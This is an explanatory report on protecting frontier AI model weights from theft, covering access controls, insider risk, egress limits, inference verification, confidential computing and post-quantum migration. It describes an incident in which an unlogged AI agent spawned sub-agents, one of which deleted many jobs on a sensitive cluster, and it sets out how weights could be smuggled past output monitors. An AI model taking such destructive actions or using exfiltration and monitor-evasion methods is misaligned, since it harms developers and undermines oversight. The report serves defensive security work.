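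Anthropic applies these controls under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger tier of safeguards, which aims to protect weights against most attackers outside governments. ASL-3 does not aim to protect against states that target the company specifically, or against "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, so the term covers people regardless of skill. Two-party authorisation still makes theft riskier for them, since it leaves a written reason and a witness, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections are robust against them.

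Outsiders also can't easily tell how often staff bypass the process. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to resolve and reduce exceptions to its controls, track how promptly it closed them, and automate more of the checking. This is sensible, because an exception with an owner and an end date is much less likely to become permanent. The public version of the August 2026 report lists ten controls on weights, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There are good reasons not to tell attackers where the gaps are, but readers therefore can't tell how completely the controls apply.

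### Using the weights without being able to read them

Developers can reduce requests for access to the weights by letting people do their work without them. Most customers already use models this way. They send queries to a service that runs the model and returns the answers, so they never hold the weights. A hardened interface gives the developer's own staff the same kind of access.

A researcher might ask such a service to run a set of test questions, or to fine-tune a model on a named dataset and report the results. The service reads the weights on a protected machine, does the work and returns text or measurements. It saves any new version of the model in the protected store. RAND recommends that the code behind the interface offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside software as possible.

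Shah and colleagues propose using such interfaces to limit how many people acting alone can access the weights. The interfaces must support normal machine learning work so that staff can develop models through them. The developer can then concentrate on securing the interfaces. Applications that use the model should also connect through a narrow interface. The paper compares this approach to the safe proxies in Google's cloud systems, which are programs that control engineers' access to the machines they manage.

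How well the interface protects the weights depends on what code the service will run. Training code has to read and change the weights, and researchers rewrite that code constantly. If the service runs any program a researcher submits next to the weights, the program can read the raw file and try to send it out, so the interface protects very little. The developer then has to restrict what researchers can submit, have someone review new code before it runs, or use egress limits to restrict how much data the code can send out.

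This slows some kinds of work much more than others. Testing a model's answers or fine-tuning it by a standard method takes hardly any longer once the tools exist. Debugging a failed training run and tuning code for a new chip are slower. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, is also slower, because researchers want to inspect and alter internal numbers in ways the tools weren't designed for. Each new kind of experiment needs either a new feature in the interface or an exception to the rule.

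Developers can reduce exceptions by tracking why people request them. If ten researchers a month request raw weights to measure the same internal quantity, engineers can add that measurement to the service. Researchers can also test ideas on small models whose theft would matter less, and move to the largest model only when an idea works. RAND excluded research on smaller models from the environments it set out to protect.

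Outside testers and early customers can also use the model through an interface. Llama's weights leaked in 2023 after Meta had given copies to approved researchers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* recommends giving outsiders access through a service if they need only the model's output.

Even a well-built interface reveals some information about the model. Carlini and others (2024), cited by Shah and colleagues, showed that someone who sends a model enough questions can recover approximate weights or details of its architecture. RAND's experts thought this was an unlikely route to the weights for most attackers. A developer can make it harder by limiting how many questions one account may ask, as RAND suggests at SL3, and by returning only the answer, without the probabilities behind it.

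### Employees who misuse their access

RAND's second security level (SL2) excludes insiders from its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND first includes a formal insider programme at SL3, to deal with people whom the other measures allow in.

The programme starts with vetting. An employer can verify a candidate's identity, work history and references, and can repeat the checks before giving someone access to weights, since people's circumstances change after they are hired. These checks catch people who lie carelessly, but they are much less effective against a candidate whom a state has prepared well. Employers also have no access to intelligence files, which is one argument for government vetting.

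Separation of duties means that no one holds two roles that together would let them steal the weights and hide the theft. For example, the person who approves access to the weights should not also be able to edit the logs. The rule has to cover changes to software too, because an engineer who can change the approval system without a second person can approve anything. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code behind its security systems, and has engineers sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody can submit one under someone else's name. Small teams find the rule hard to follow when a service fails at night and only one person is available. Companies therefore often keep an emergency account that bypasses the normal approvals, and they should check every use of it the next day.

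Software can also look for unusual access, such as a researcher who opens models unrelated to their project or downloads far more than their colleagues. Such detection could be improved, since Google noticed Linwei Ding's copying only after it had gone on for a year. But most of the employees flagged will probably be honest, because thieves are rare and honest people often behave unusually. Suppose that one of 1,000 employees is stealing, and that a detector flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest people each month. In a month, it will flag about ten honest employees and probably the thief. Companies should therefore check the records quietly after an alert before accusing anyone.

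When employees leave, the company has to close their accounts, collect their devices and keys, and change any shared passwords they knew. Companies often forget accounts at suppliers, which can leave former employees with access. Time-limited access makes offboarding easier because most permissions will already have expired. The company should also review what departing employees accessed in their last weeks, because someone who plans to take files to a competitor will usually do so before resigning. These steps can't protect information that former employees remember.

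Insiders at the cloud companies that host models could also misuse their access. Anthropic requires these companies to have protections equivalent to its own, including audit logs and controls on who can approve access. The developer still depends on the cloud company's managers to enforce these protections.

Staff should be able to report their own mistakes, such as copying a checkpoint to the wrong place, and worries about colleagues through the same channel they use to report odd approaches from recruiters. RAND includes a reporting programme at SL3. Such a programme works only if people don't suffer for admitting honest mistakes and reports about a manager go to someone else.

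### The cost in trust and privacy

Monitoring access to the weights is a fairly small intrusion because it affects few people and covers only their work, and RAND wants staff to know about it. Monitoring messages, web browsing and personal devices might reveal much earlier that someone is trying to recruit an employee to steal the weights, but it also exposes employees' private lives to their employer. Researchers who feel under suspicion may leave or stop reporting problems, and the damage is worse if a company watches people more closely because of where they were born. Companies could easily underestimate this harm because a theft is more visible than the reason someone resigned.

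Monitoring can also conflict with customers' privacy. At Anthropic, an AI supervisor checks a sample of the actions that the company's coding tool takes for more than 90% of employees. Anthropic says a small minority opted out, for example because they handle user data that needs protections the monitor cannot yet provide.

Exemptions like these may be justified, but they leave gaps. In one incident that ai.rud.is describes, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

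A company could use access logs to look for whistleblowers, because logs that show who read the weights may also show who opened a document before a journalist received it. To guard against this, a developer can tell staff in writing what it records and how long it keeps the records, require two people to approve any search of an individual's records, and log each search.

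## Can limits on outgoing data stop stolen weights from leaving?

An intruder who gets past the access controls still has to copy the weights to their own computer. Unless someone carries a drive out of the building, the weights have to leave through the data centre's network connection, and the developer can cap how much data that connection lets out in a given time. This cap, called an egress limit, can be set low because most of what legitimately leaves the machines running a model is text, which is small. Weights take up a terabyte or more, so a low cap can stretch the theft from hours to weeks, which gives the security team time to notice it and cut the connection. An egress limit does little to stop the theft of something as small as a password.

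### How much time a cap gives

The length of the theft depends on the size of the file and the cap (a byte is eight bits):

transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ cap in bits per second

The table applies this to a one-terabyte file. The last two columns assume that the thief compresses the file before sending it.

| Cap on outgoing data | No compression | Fourfold compression | Sixteenfold compression |
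|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 5.8 days |

Extra time helps only if the developer is likely to notice the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, p, of noticing on each day:

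chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds = (1 − p)ᵀ

If p, the daily chance of detecting the theft, is 5%, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds 62% of the time, and one who needs 93 days succeeds less than 1% of the time. But if p is 0.1%, the value Brown and colleagues assumed for a careful attacker, even the 93-day theft succeeds 91% of the time, so a cap does very little to stop theft without good monitoring.

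Developers commonly run models at up to fourfold compression. A thief can go further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently straight away and some extra training can repair part of the damage. Brown and colleagues put the achievable compression at 16 to 100 times, measured from weights stored in two bytes each. (A file that already uses one byte per weight would shrink by half as much.)

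Brown and colleagues have much better evidence for the lower figure than for the higher one. A model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 56.5% to 54.9% on a multiple-choice knowledge test after roughly sixteenfold compression and retraining. A model with 7 billion weights, which they retrained far less, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about tenfold compression. The hundredfold figure is based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and they did not fully test what that model could still do. They also found signs that larger models compress more easily, so a developer would be unwise to assume that fourfold compression is the limit.

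Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records which server a copy came from and when. It can't prevent a theft, but it can show the developer where the leak was. The watermark survived a short round of further training intact, though they did not test it against a thief who was trying to remove it.

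### From proposal to practice

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the case for these caps in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Caps appealed to him because they are simple. A developer can't easily prove that thousands of servers are free of flaws, but it can count the data passing through one cable, even if an attacker controls every server behind it. Greenblatt, who said he had no expertise in security, saw about a 25% chance that caps could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals the weights without defeating the building's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that caps are a useful layer of defence.

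Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. It called these egress limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls, many of which followed established practice. It hoped to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Any developer can get this benefit, even if its cap is still too high to stop a theft.

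Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists egress limits first among its controls on weights. It says they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than the 2025 goal. Neither report gives the actual rate, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for Anthropic's models.

### The trouble with popular models

A developer can't set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. Suppose a service produces 100 billion tokens a day at four bytes each, or 400 gigabytes. Its ordinary output then matches the size of a one-terabyte model every two and a half days. The average rate is 37 megabits per second, so a cap of 10 megabits per second would cut off most customers. This volume is realistic, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day.

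Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, roughly estimates that OpenAI outputs one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights take up one terabyte. On those numbers, a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. A reader replying to the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and each data centre's daily output, which gives a similar ratio. These are guesses from public traffic figures, and only the developers know the real numbers.

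A thief who used the whole connection would soon be noticed because customers would stop getting answers, but one who used only the capacity left spare for busy hours would not delay anyone's answer. If the service in the example averages 37 megabits per second under a cap of 60, the spare 23 are enough to send out a terabyte in four days. The developer also has to add up the caps at all its sites. Ten data centres capped at 1 megabit per second each can together leak a model in 9.3 days, the same as one site capped at 10.

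Images, audio and video make outgoing data much harder to limit. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives ten pages of text a day accounts for 240,000 bits. One image a day adds about 50 times as much, and half an hour of video adds 37,500 times as much. They suggest keeping the main model on separate machines from those that produce the finished media, so that only a small stream of data has to leave the machines with the valuable weights.

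Greenblatt proposed several ways to reduce the amount of text that has to leave. Customers already have their own questions, so only the answers need to leave. Discarded drafts and most of the model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside, and researchers who generate large amounts of output can work on computers in an adjoining building with its own limit on outgoing data.

The developer can also compress the answers. A small language model, whose theft would matter less, runs on both sides of the cap and predicts each next token. When its prediction is good, the inner side sends almost nothing, and the outer side reconstructs the text exactly. Rinberg and four colleagues found that this cut the text of real chatbot conversations to 18% of its original size, or 9% with small models adapted to the topic. Lowering the cap to match extends the one-day delay to 5 or 10 days. On mathematics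 and coding problems, asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible roughly doubled the delay again, to 20 days, though customers then get a different text.

In their most extreme method, the small model drafts an answer and asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. If this worked every time, the delay would be about 250 days. In tests, it closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier problems and 7–38% on harder ones. Rinberg says it is not ready for use.

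Compression helps both the developer and the thief, because the protection depends on the size of the compressed weights relative to the compressed traffic. If a developer shrinks its answers tenfold and a thief shrinks the weights sixteenfold, the thief gains more. A shift toward smaller models may also help the thief. A later comment under the upload-limits post, apparently by Greenblatt, calls the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because companies had begun to serve smaller models.

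Caps on outgoing data are much easier to apply before a model has customers. A model being tested inside the company produces far less text than a public service, so the developer can set a much lower cap on its cluster. The developer still needs a separate, closely supervised way to send the weights to other data centres at release, because that legitimate transfer looks exactly like a theft.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

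A cap on outgoing data that is high enough for customers' answers could still let an intruder who controls the servers smuggle weights out inside those answers. An early proposal, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024), suggested using a language model to measure how predictable the outgoing text is and flag text that looks unnatural. This would catch crude attempts, but a skilled attacker can hide weights in text that reads normally.

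*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter test that checks whether the model would really have produced a given answer. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same text.

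In this design, a gateway logs every question and answer, along with the seed and model version. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample and compares the results, and the security team investigates large differences. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server already has the finished text and can process it in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The server also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers have been tampered with, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

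The comparison is imperfect because two runs sometimes pick different tokens even when nobody has tampered with them. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may add them up in a different order from an idle one. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to an OpenAI model 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points they examined, every run that reached that point continued with the same token, and most of the remaining points had two continuations. The trusted server has to accept these differences, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

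To limit the damage, they calculated the most that any attacker could send without failing the check. If the server would accept only one token at some position, that token can carry no hidden information, and if it would accept two, it can carry at most one bit. Adding this up over a whole answer gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on the attacker's method:

most hidden bits in an answer = sum over its tokens of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

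The researchers tested the check on 500 prompts with open models of 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the information in the output, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, a one-terabyte model behind a service with about a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days to steal instead of one. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would cut that to about 12 days. The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as 0.01 in one place and 0.01%, a hundred times lower, in another.

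Later work found a serious problem with false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 rule by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. On three of four models, this raised an alarm on every simulated stream of 250 honest answers. On the fourth, it did so on 98% of streams in one set of tests and on all of them in the other. It also completely missed the simpler of two attacks. The 2025 paper had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so these results cover only one way of using its rule, but they show that the choice matters a great deal.

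One monitor keeps a score across many answers. The score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a difference that rounding rarely causes, and falls otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. To calibrate it, the developer first measures how often such differences occur in honest traffic. The chance of even one false alarm then stays below 1% however long the monitor runs, if the traffic and software remain similar to those used for calibration.

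This monitor caught every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch. On one model, the monitor failed to catch any of these attacks within 250 answers, including one that leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, our service with 100 billion tokens a day would take about seven years to leak a terabyte, even if the intruder used every answer. At the same rate, the intruder could send a 256-bit cryptographic key in fewer than 9,000 tokens.

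Both papers have a co-author from Anthropic, but neither describes a leading developer using these checks on its live service. The checks work only if the intruder cannot control the trusted server, alter the logs, choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check, and these conditions are hard to meet. A developer could build a trial version now, which would also help it find ordinary software faults, but the developer would need to solve the problem of false alarms before letting the system block traffic automatically.

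### Limits in software and limits in hardware

Firewalls and cloud network settings can already cap outgoing traffic, and a developer can start using them within months. A sensible first step is to measure all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights, close unneeded connections, and set an alarm that goes off before traffic reaches the cap. The developer should also limit the data that leaves in logs. A participant in the online discussion *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter without getting caught?* observed that a developer can cut this data much more aggressively than it can cut its answers to customers.

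An intruder who takes over the firewall, or the account of someone who manages it, can raise or remove a software limit on outgoing data and copy the weights in hours. Enforcing the limit on a separate device that the model's servers can't control, and requiring two people to approve any change, makes this harder.

A limit built into hardware stays in place even if the intruder controls all the software. An intruder can speed up a fast port that was configured to run slowly, but not one that can physically carry only 10 megabits per second. Greenblatt also suggested splitting the signal in the outgoing cable so that several independent devices can count the data. Each device would have a screen for staff to read and no internet connection. One-way links could handle incoming data. Slow ports, signal splitters and one-way links are on sale today, but putting a large commercial service behind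 them means redesigning its network. RAND asks for a hardware limit only at SL4, and the leading developers do not appear to have described one in public. Anthropic describes its controls as "network-level restrictions", which does not specify how much of the limit is in hardware.

### What gets past a cap

An egress limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive. Taking a terabyte out of the building in five minutes is equivalent to a transfer rate of nearly 27 gigabits per second, faster than any rate in the table. Developers therefore need to encrypt the drives, search people who leave the rooms that hold them, and destroy old drives under supervision.

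Small secrets can also get past a cap on outgoing data. At 1 megabit per second, a thief can take 100 megabytes in 13 minutes, which is enough for a lot of training code or for a small set of added weights that adapts a public model to a company's private use. A cryptographic key takes less than a thousandth of a second. If an encrypted backup of the weights is stored somewhere with weaker protection, a thief can copy it without being slowed by the cap and then needs only the key from the capped system, so the cap has to cover backups too.

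A cap also doesn't prevent an intruder from using the model where it is. Someone who controls the servers can run it without the usual monitoring and send out only the answers. Greenblatt thought this was probably much less harmful than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems.

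## What can secure hardware and encryption do today?

An egress limit slows the theft of model weights but leaves the stolen file readable. Encryption makes the file useless unless the thief also has the key, a short secret number that turns the scrambled file back into weights. How well encryption protects the weights depends on what the developer is doing with them at the time.

Developers can already encrypt weights in storage easily. The standard method, AES, runs on any modern server. A single processor core can encrypt several gigabytes a second, so a one-terabyte model takes a few minutes. Someone who then steals a disk or copies a backup gets nothing usable. Developers can also easily protect weights in transit between data centres with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites. The two machines agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything they send.

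Weights are hardest to protect while they are in use, because a chip needs the unencrypted weights for its calculations. An ordinary server decrypts them into memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can read them without breaking the encryption.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), judged it too immature for AI models. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on protected services for language models, still described the overhead of purely cryptographic methods as impractical at the scale of these models. The usable alternative is confidential computing, in which the machine decrypts the weights only in a protected area that its operator cannot read.

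### How the key reaches the server

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, blocks every other program from reading it (including the operating system), and turns off the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design releases the key in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one held by a key service, a system that only stores and uses keys. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
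2. As the server starts, a security chip calculates a hash (a checksum that is very hard to forge) of each piece of software that loads.
3. The program in the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave can decrypt it with the private key. The hardware then signs a document that contains the hashes and the public key. This signed document is the attestation.
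4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and loads them onto the AI chip. Only the model's answers leave.

An intruder who controls the rest of the server can copy the encrypted file and record the messages, but can't read either. If the intruder alters the enclave's program so that it saves the weights, the hash changes and the key service won't release the key.

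The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but someone who hijacks the developer's administrator account can change the rule about who may decrypt the weights, and then decrypt them without an enclave. A developer can instead run its own key service on its own machine, which is harder to build, or run it inside the enclave so that the key never exists anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the enclave. For a model that few people use, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

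The enclave's program handles decrypted weights, so even an approved version can leak them if it has a bug or if an attacker inserted malicious code on the machine that built it. The paper recommends keeping the program small and having two parties build it separately from the same source code and compare the results. If the developer fixes a flaw but forgets to remove the old version from the approved list, an intruder can still start the old version, receive the key in the normal way and exploit the flaw.

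### Anthropic's small trusted loader

Anthropic's companion post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, described a version the company was building for itself. Not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic put the protection into a small program called a loader. The loader runs on its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The rest of the system interacts with the loader as if it were an AI chip that takes in encrypted data and returns encrypted answers. Engineers can keep changing the rest of the system without putting the weights at risk.

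The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. This helps with the main weakness of hardened interfaces, which is that researchers might run unreviewed code next to the weights. Anthropic also considered making the loader refuse any request that a safety classifier had not signed, which could stop some misuse by an intruder who runs the model in place.

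Anthropic said the features for sharing encrypted memory between a main processor and an AI chip were not yet well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure their buildings and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. It described the work as early research and said it was too soon to forecast which features would follow.

### Which chips, how many, and how much slower

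Nvidia's H100 was the first widely used AI chip with built-in confidential computing. It can receive encrypted data, decrypt it in its own memory and produce its own attestation. Nvidia's later H200 and Blackwell chips also have confidential computing. Support on other companies' chips varies, which matters to a developer like Anthropic that rents several kinds.

The chips that share a large model exchange data constantly, and anyone who can tap an unencrypted link between them can read the data passing over it. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers neither these links nor training. Nvidia added encryption for links between chips in its Blackwell generation, and in January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend this protection to a full rack of 72 chips. But the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips in many racks.

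The slowdown is small when running a finished model. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data on its way into the chip, which matters less for a large model because it does more calculation for each piece of data it receives. Zhu's team works with Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, so the team had an interest in finding a low figure.

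Protection slows training much more. Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that four protected chips training a model together took on average eight times as long per step as unprotected chips, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. The chips have to combine their results after every step, and each exchange requires encryption, decryption and a check for tampering. Newer chips that encrypt their links in hardware should reduce this slowdown, but a developer would want measurements from a large cluster before relying on them. Until then, the weights are exposed during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest hardening the training servers, encrypting the model as soon as it is finished, and destroying the unencrypted copy.

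The best-known large deployments protect users' data rather than weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024), Google's Private AI Compute (2025) and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp (2025) run models on servers built so that the company cannot read what users send. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the same design can keep weights encrypted outside the protected area, so a thief would have to break the protections that guard users' queries. It gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027.

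### Attackers who can touch the machine

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on enclaves. In all three, an attacker with physical access to a server fits a small circuit board between its processor and its memory. The processors encrypted memory so that the same data at the same location always became the same scrambled pattern, and an attacker who recorded the traffic could learn a lot from the repeats.

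The Battering RAM attack needed about $50 of parts and worked on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 and worked on the current type. TEE.fail extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips as well.

A stolen signing key is more dangerous than the loss of one server. An attacker could buy a processor, extract its signing key at home, and use it to sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine processor of that type, it will send the attacker's computer the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, but would not have to enter the data centre. A developer can make this attack much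 harder now by recording the identity of each processor when it is installed and releasing keys only to those processors.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable for chips sold to ordinary companies, whose servers sit in guarded buildings, but it does not suit a developer worried about a bribed technician. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include an enclave protected against physical attack, so today's products alone do not meet that standard.

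Confidential computing is useful now against remote attackers. It can stop professional criminals (OC2) and many crime syndicates (OC3) who have taken over a server or storage account, as well as cloud administrators who have no physical access to the hardware. A state agency (OC4) would have to find a flaw in the enclave or send someone into the building, and it could plausibly do either. An insider who can approve the enclave's software can bypass the protection entirely unless a second person reviews the change.

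### A sealed device for the weights

RAND's proposed weight module is meant to close the gap in physical protection. It is a sealed device that would answer queries without releasing the weights. Unlike an enclave, which sits inside a general-purpose computer, the module would do only this job, through a narrow connection, and would have no command for reading the weights.

The seal could work like the hardware security modules that banks use. Many of these contain a fine mesh of wires or other sensors, and erase their keys if someone drills into the case. A weight module could store the weights encrypted and keep the key in a small chip protected in the same way. Erasing the key takes a fraction of a second, far less time than erasing a terabyte of weights. But the decrypted weights would still be in the AI chips' memory while the model was running, so the seal has to detect an intruder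 and cut the power before anyone can reach that memory.

The seal also has to enclose something much larger and hotter than a bank's device. A rack of 72 current AI chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as fifty electric kettles. It needs liquid cooling, and every coolant pipe and cable has to pass through a hole in the seal.

Repairs are another problem, because technicians need to open machines that fail often, and each opening gives an attacker an opportunity. While training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced most of them to hardware. The designers could include spare chips and retire the whole module when too many fail, but this would be expensive.

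The module also has to support new model layouts, because developers change them often and a device that ran only one would soon be obsolete. But if the module accepts new software, an attacker may be able to load a program that sends out the weights, so that software needs the same review and signing as the code in an enclave. Even a perfect module couldn't prevent distillation, in which a thief trains another model on the original model's answers without needing its weights.

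None of these problems seems to require a scientific breakthrough, but someone has to design, build and attack prototypes before a developer can trust one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the module separately from confidential computing among the field's top ten priorities. A smaller version built around one server, running a model compressed enough to fit on it, would be a sensible place to start.

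### What became of OpenAI's six measures

Developers have considered some of these ideas for years. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six measures to add to ordinary security. It explained that weights are harder to guard than other valuable secrets because a model is useful only if customers and researchers can reach it. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet, by contrast, can keep its key offline.

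OpenAI wanted AI chips to have their own cryptographic identities, so that a developer could encrypt weights for a specific group of chips. It warned that confidential computing on AI chips was new, that the versions for ordinary processors had contained flaws, and that success was "far from given". The physical attacks of the following year supported this warning.

Progress on the six measures has been uneven:

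| Measure in the 2024 essay | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | On sale and practical for running models; costly for training, and weak against physical attack |
| Isolation from outside networks and from other cloud customers | Partly in use; the strictest form, working fully offline, does not suit a public service |
| Better physical and operational security for data centres | Guards, searches and two-person rules are available; remote "kill switches" that isolate a site or wipe its data need more work |
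| Audits and standards specific to AI | General security audits are routine; a standard for stopping top-priority state attacks exists only as a preliminary draft |
| AI for cyber defence | In use; OpenAI was already analysing security records with its models in 2024 |
| Resilience, redundancy and research | A principle to apply to the other five, with no finish line |

OpenAI soon described some isolation measures of its own. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company protected unreleased weights with private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic and a rule that several people must approve access. Developers can set up these established measures without new chips. The essay also made the more ambitious demand that a cloud company's engineers and technicians be unable to reach the weights at all. Amazon comes close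 for remote access, but physical access remains the weak point. It designed its Nitro servers to give its own operators no way to access them remotely, and the security company NCC Group reviewed that claim.

### Preparing for quantum computers

All of the designs above assume that attackers can't break the encryption. On 2 December 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography "as soon as possible", according to *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum Encryption Shift* (Alspach, 2026). Post-quantum cryptography means methods that should withstand a large quantum computer. Nobody has built one yet, but it could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than today's computers.

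Quantum computers threaten public-key encryption more than symmetric encryption. AES is symmetric, so the same key locks and unlocks a file. The best known general quantum attack would make a 256-bit AES key roughly as strong as a 128-bit key, which is still far too strong to break, so stored weights under 256-bit AES should be safe. Public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves use one key to lock and another to unlock, and a large quantum computer could break them completely. Developers use these methods to send keys between machines and to sign attestations and software.

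AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a reduced version of AES that repeats the scrambling step fewer times than the real one. The attack affects no system in use. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), experts told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

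A future quantum computer could expose the weights through the message that delivers their key. In step 4 above, the key service encrypts this key with the enclave's public key. If the public key is RSA or elliptic-curve, a spy could copy the encrypted weights and record the message today. A quantum computer would later decrypt the message, revealing the key to the weights. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The delay matters least to a thief who wants a model's dangerous abilities, because these last even as its commercial value fades.

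Developers can begin to protect against future quantum computers now by replacing the public-key step in their encryption with a post-quantum method. They should also restrict access to encrypted copies to make it harder for a thief to take one now and decrypt it later. The new method protects only messages sent after the switch. If a spy may have recorded an earlier message, the developer can re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but this doesn't protect any copy the spy already has.

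Attestation is less urgent because recording old signatures doesn't help an attacker, who would need a working quantum computer at the time of the attack to forge a new one. But it can be harder to upgrade, because manufacturers build some signing methods into the hardware, where a software update may not be able to replace them. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. A developer ordering servers that will run into the 2030s should therefore ask now how those servers sign attestations.

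The main American standards for replacement encryption, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about regular grids of points called lattices. Just before the eight companies' statement, Anthropic's discovery of a quantum attack made these standards a less comfortable choice. In theory, the attack's difficulty grows much more slowly than experts expected as lattice systems get larger. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic called itself "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

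CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by outside cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The reviewers expected others to improve the attack, but still advised organisations to keep migrating away from older methods, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources. They also recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics, and systems that let engineers replace a method quickly. If a good hybrid protected the delivery of a weights key, a thief would have to break both methods.

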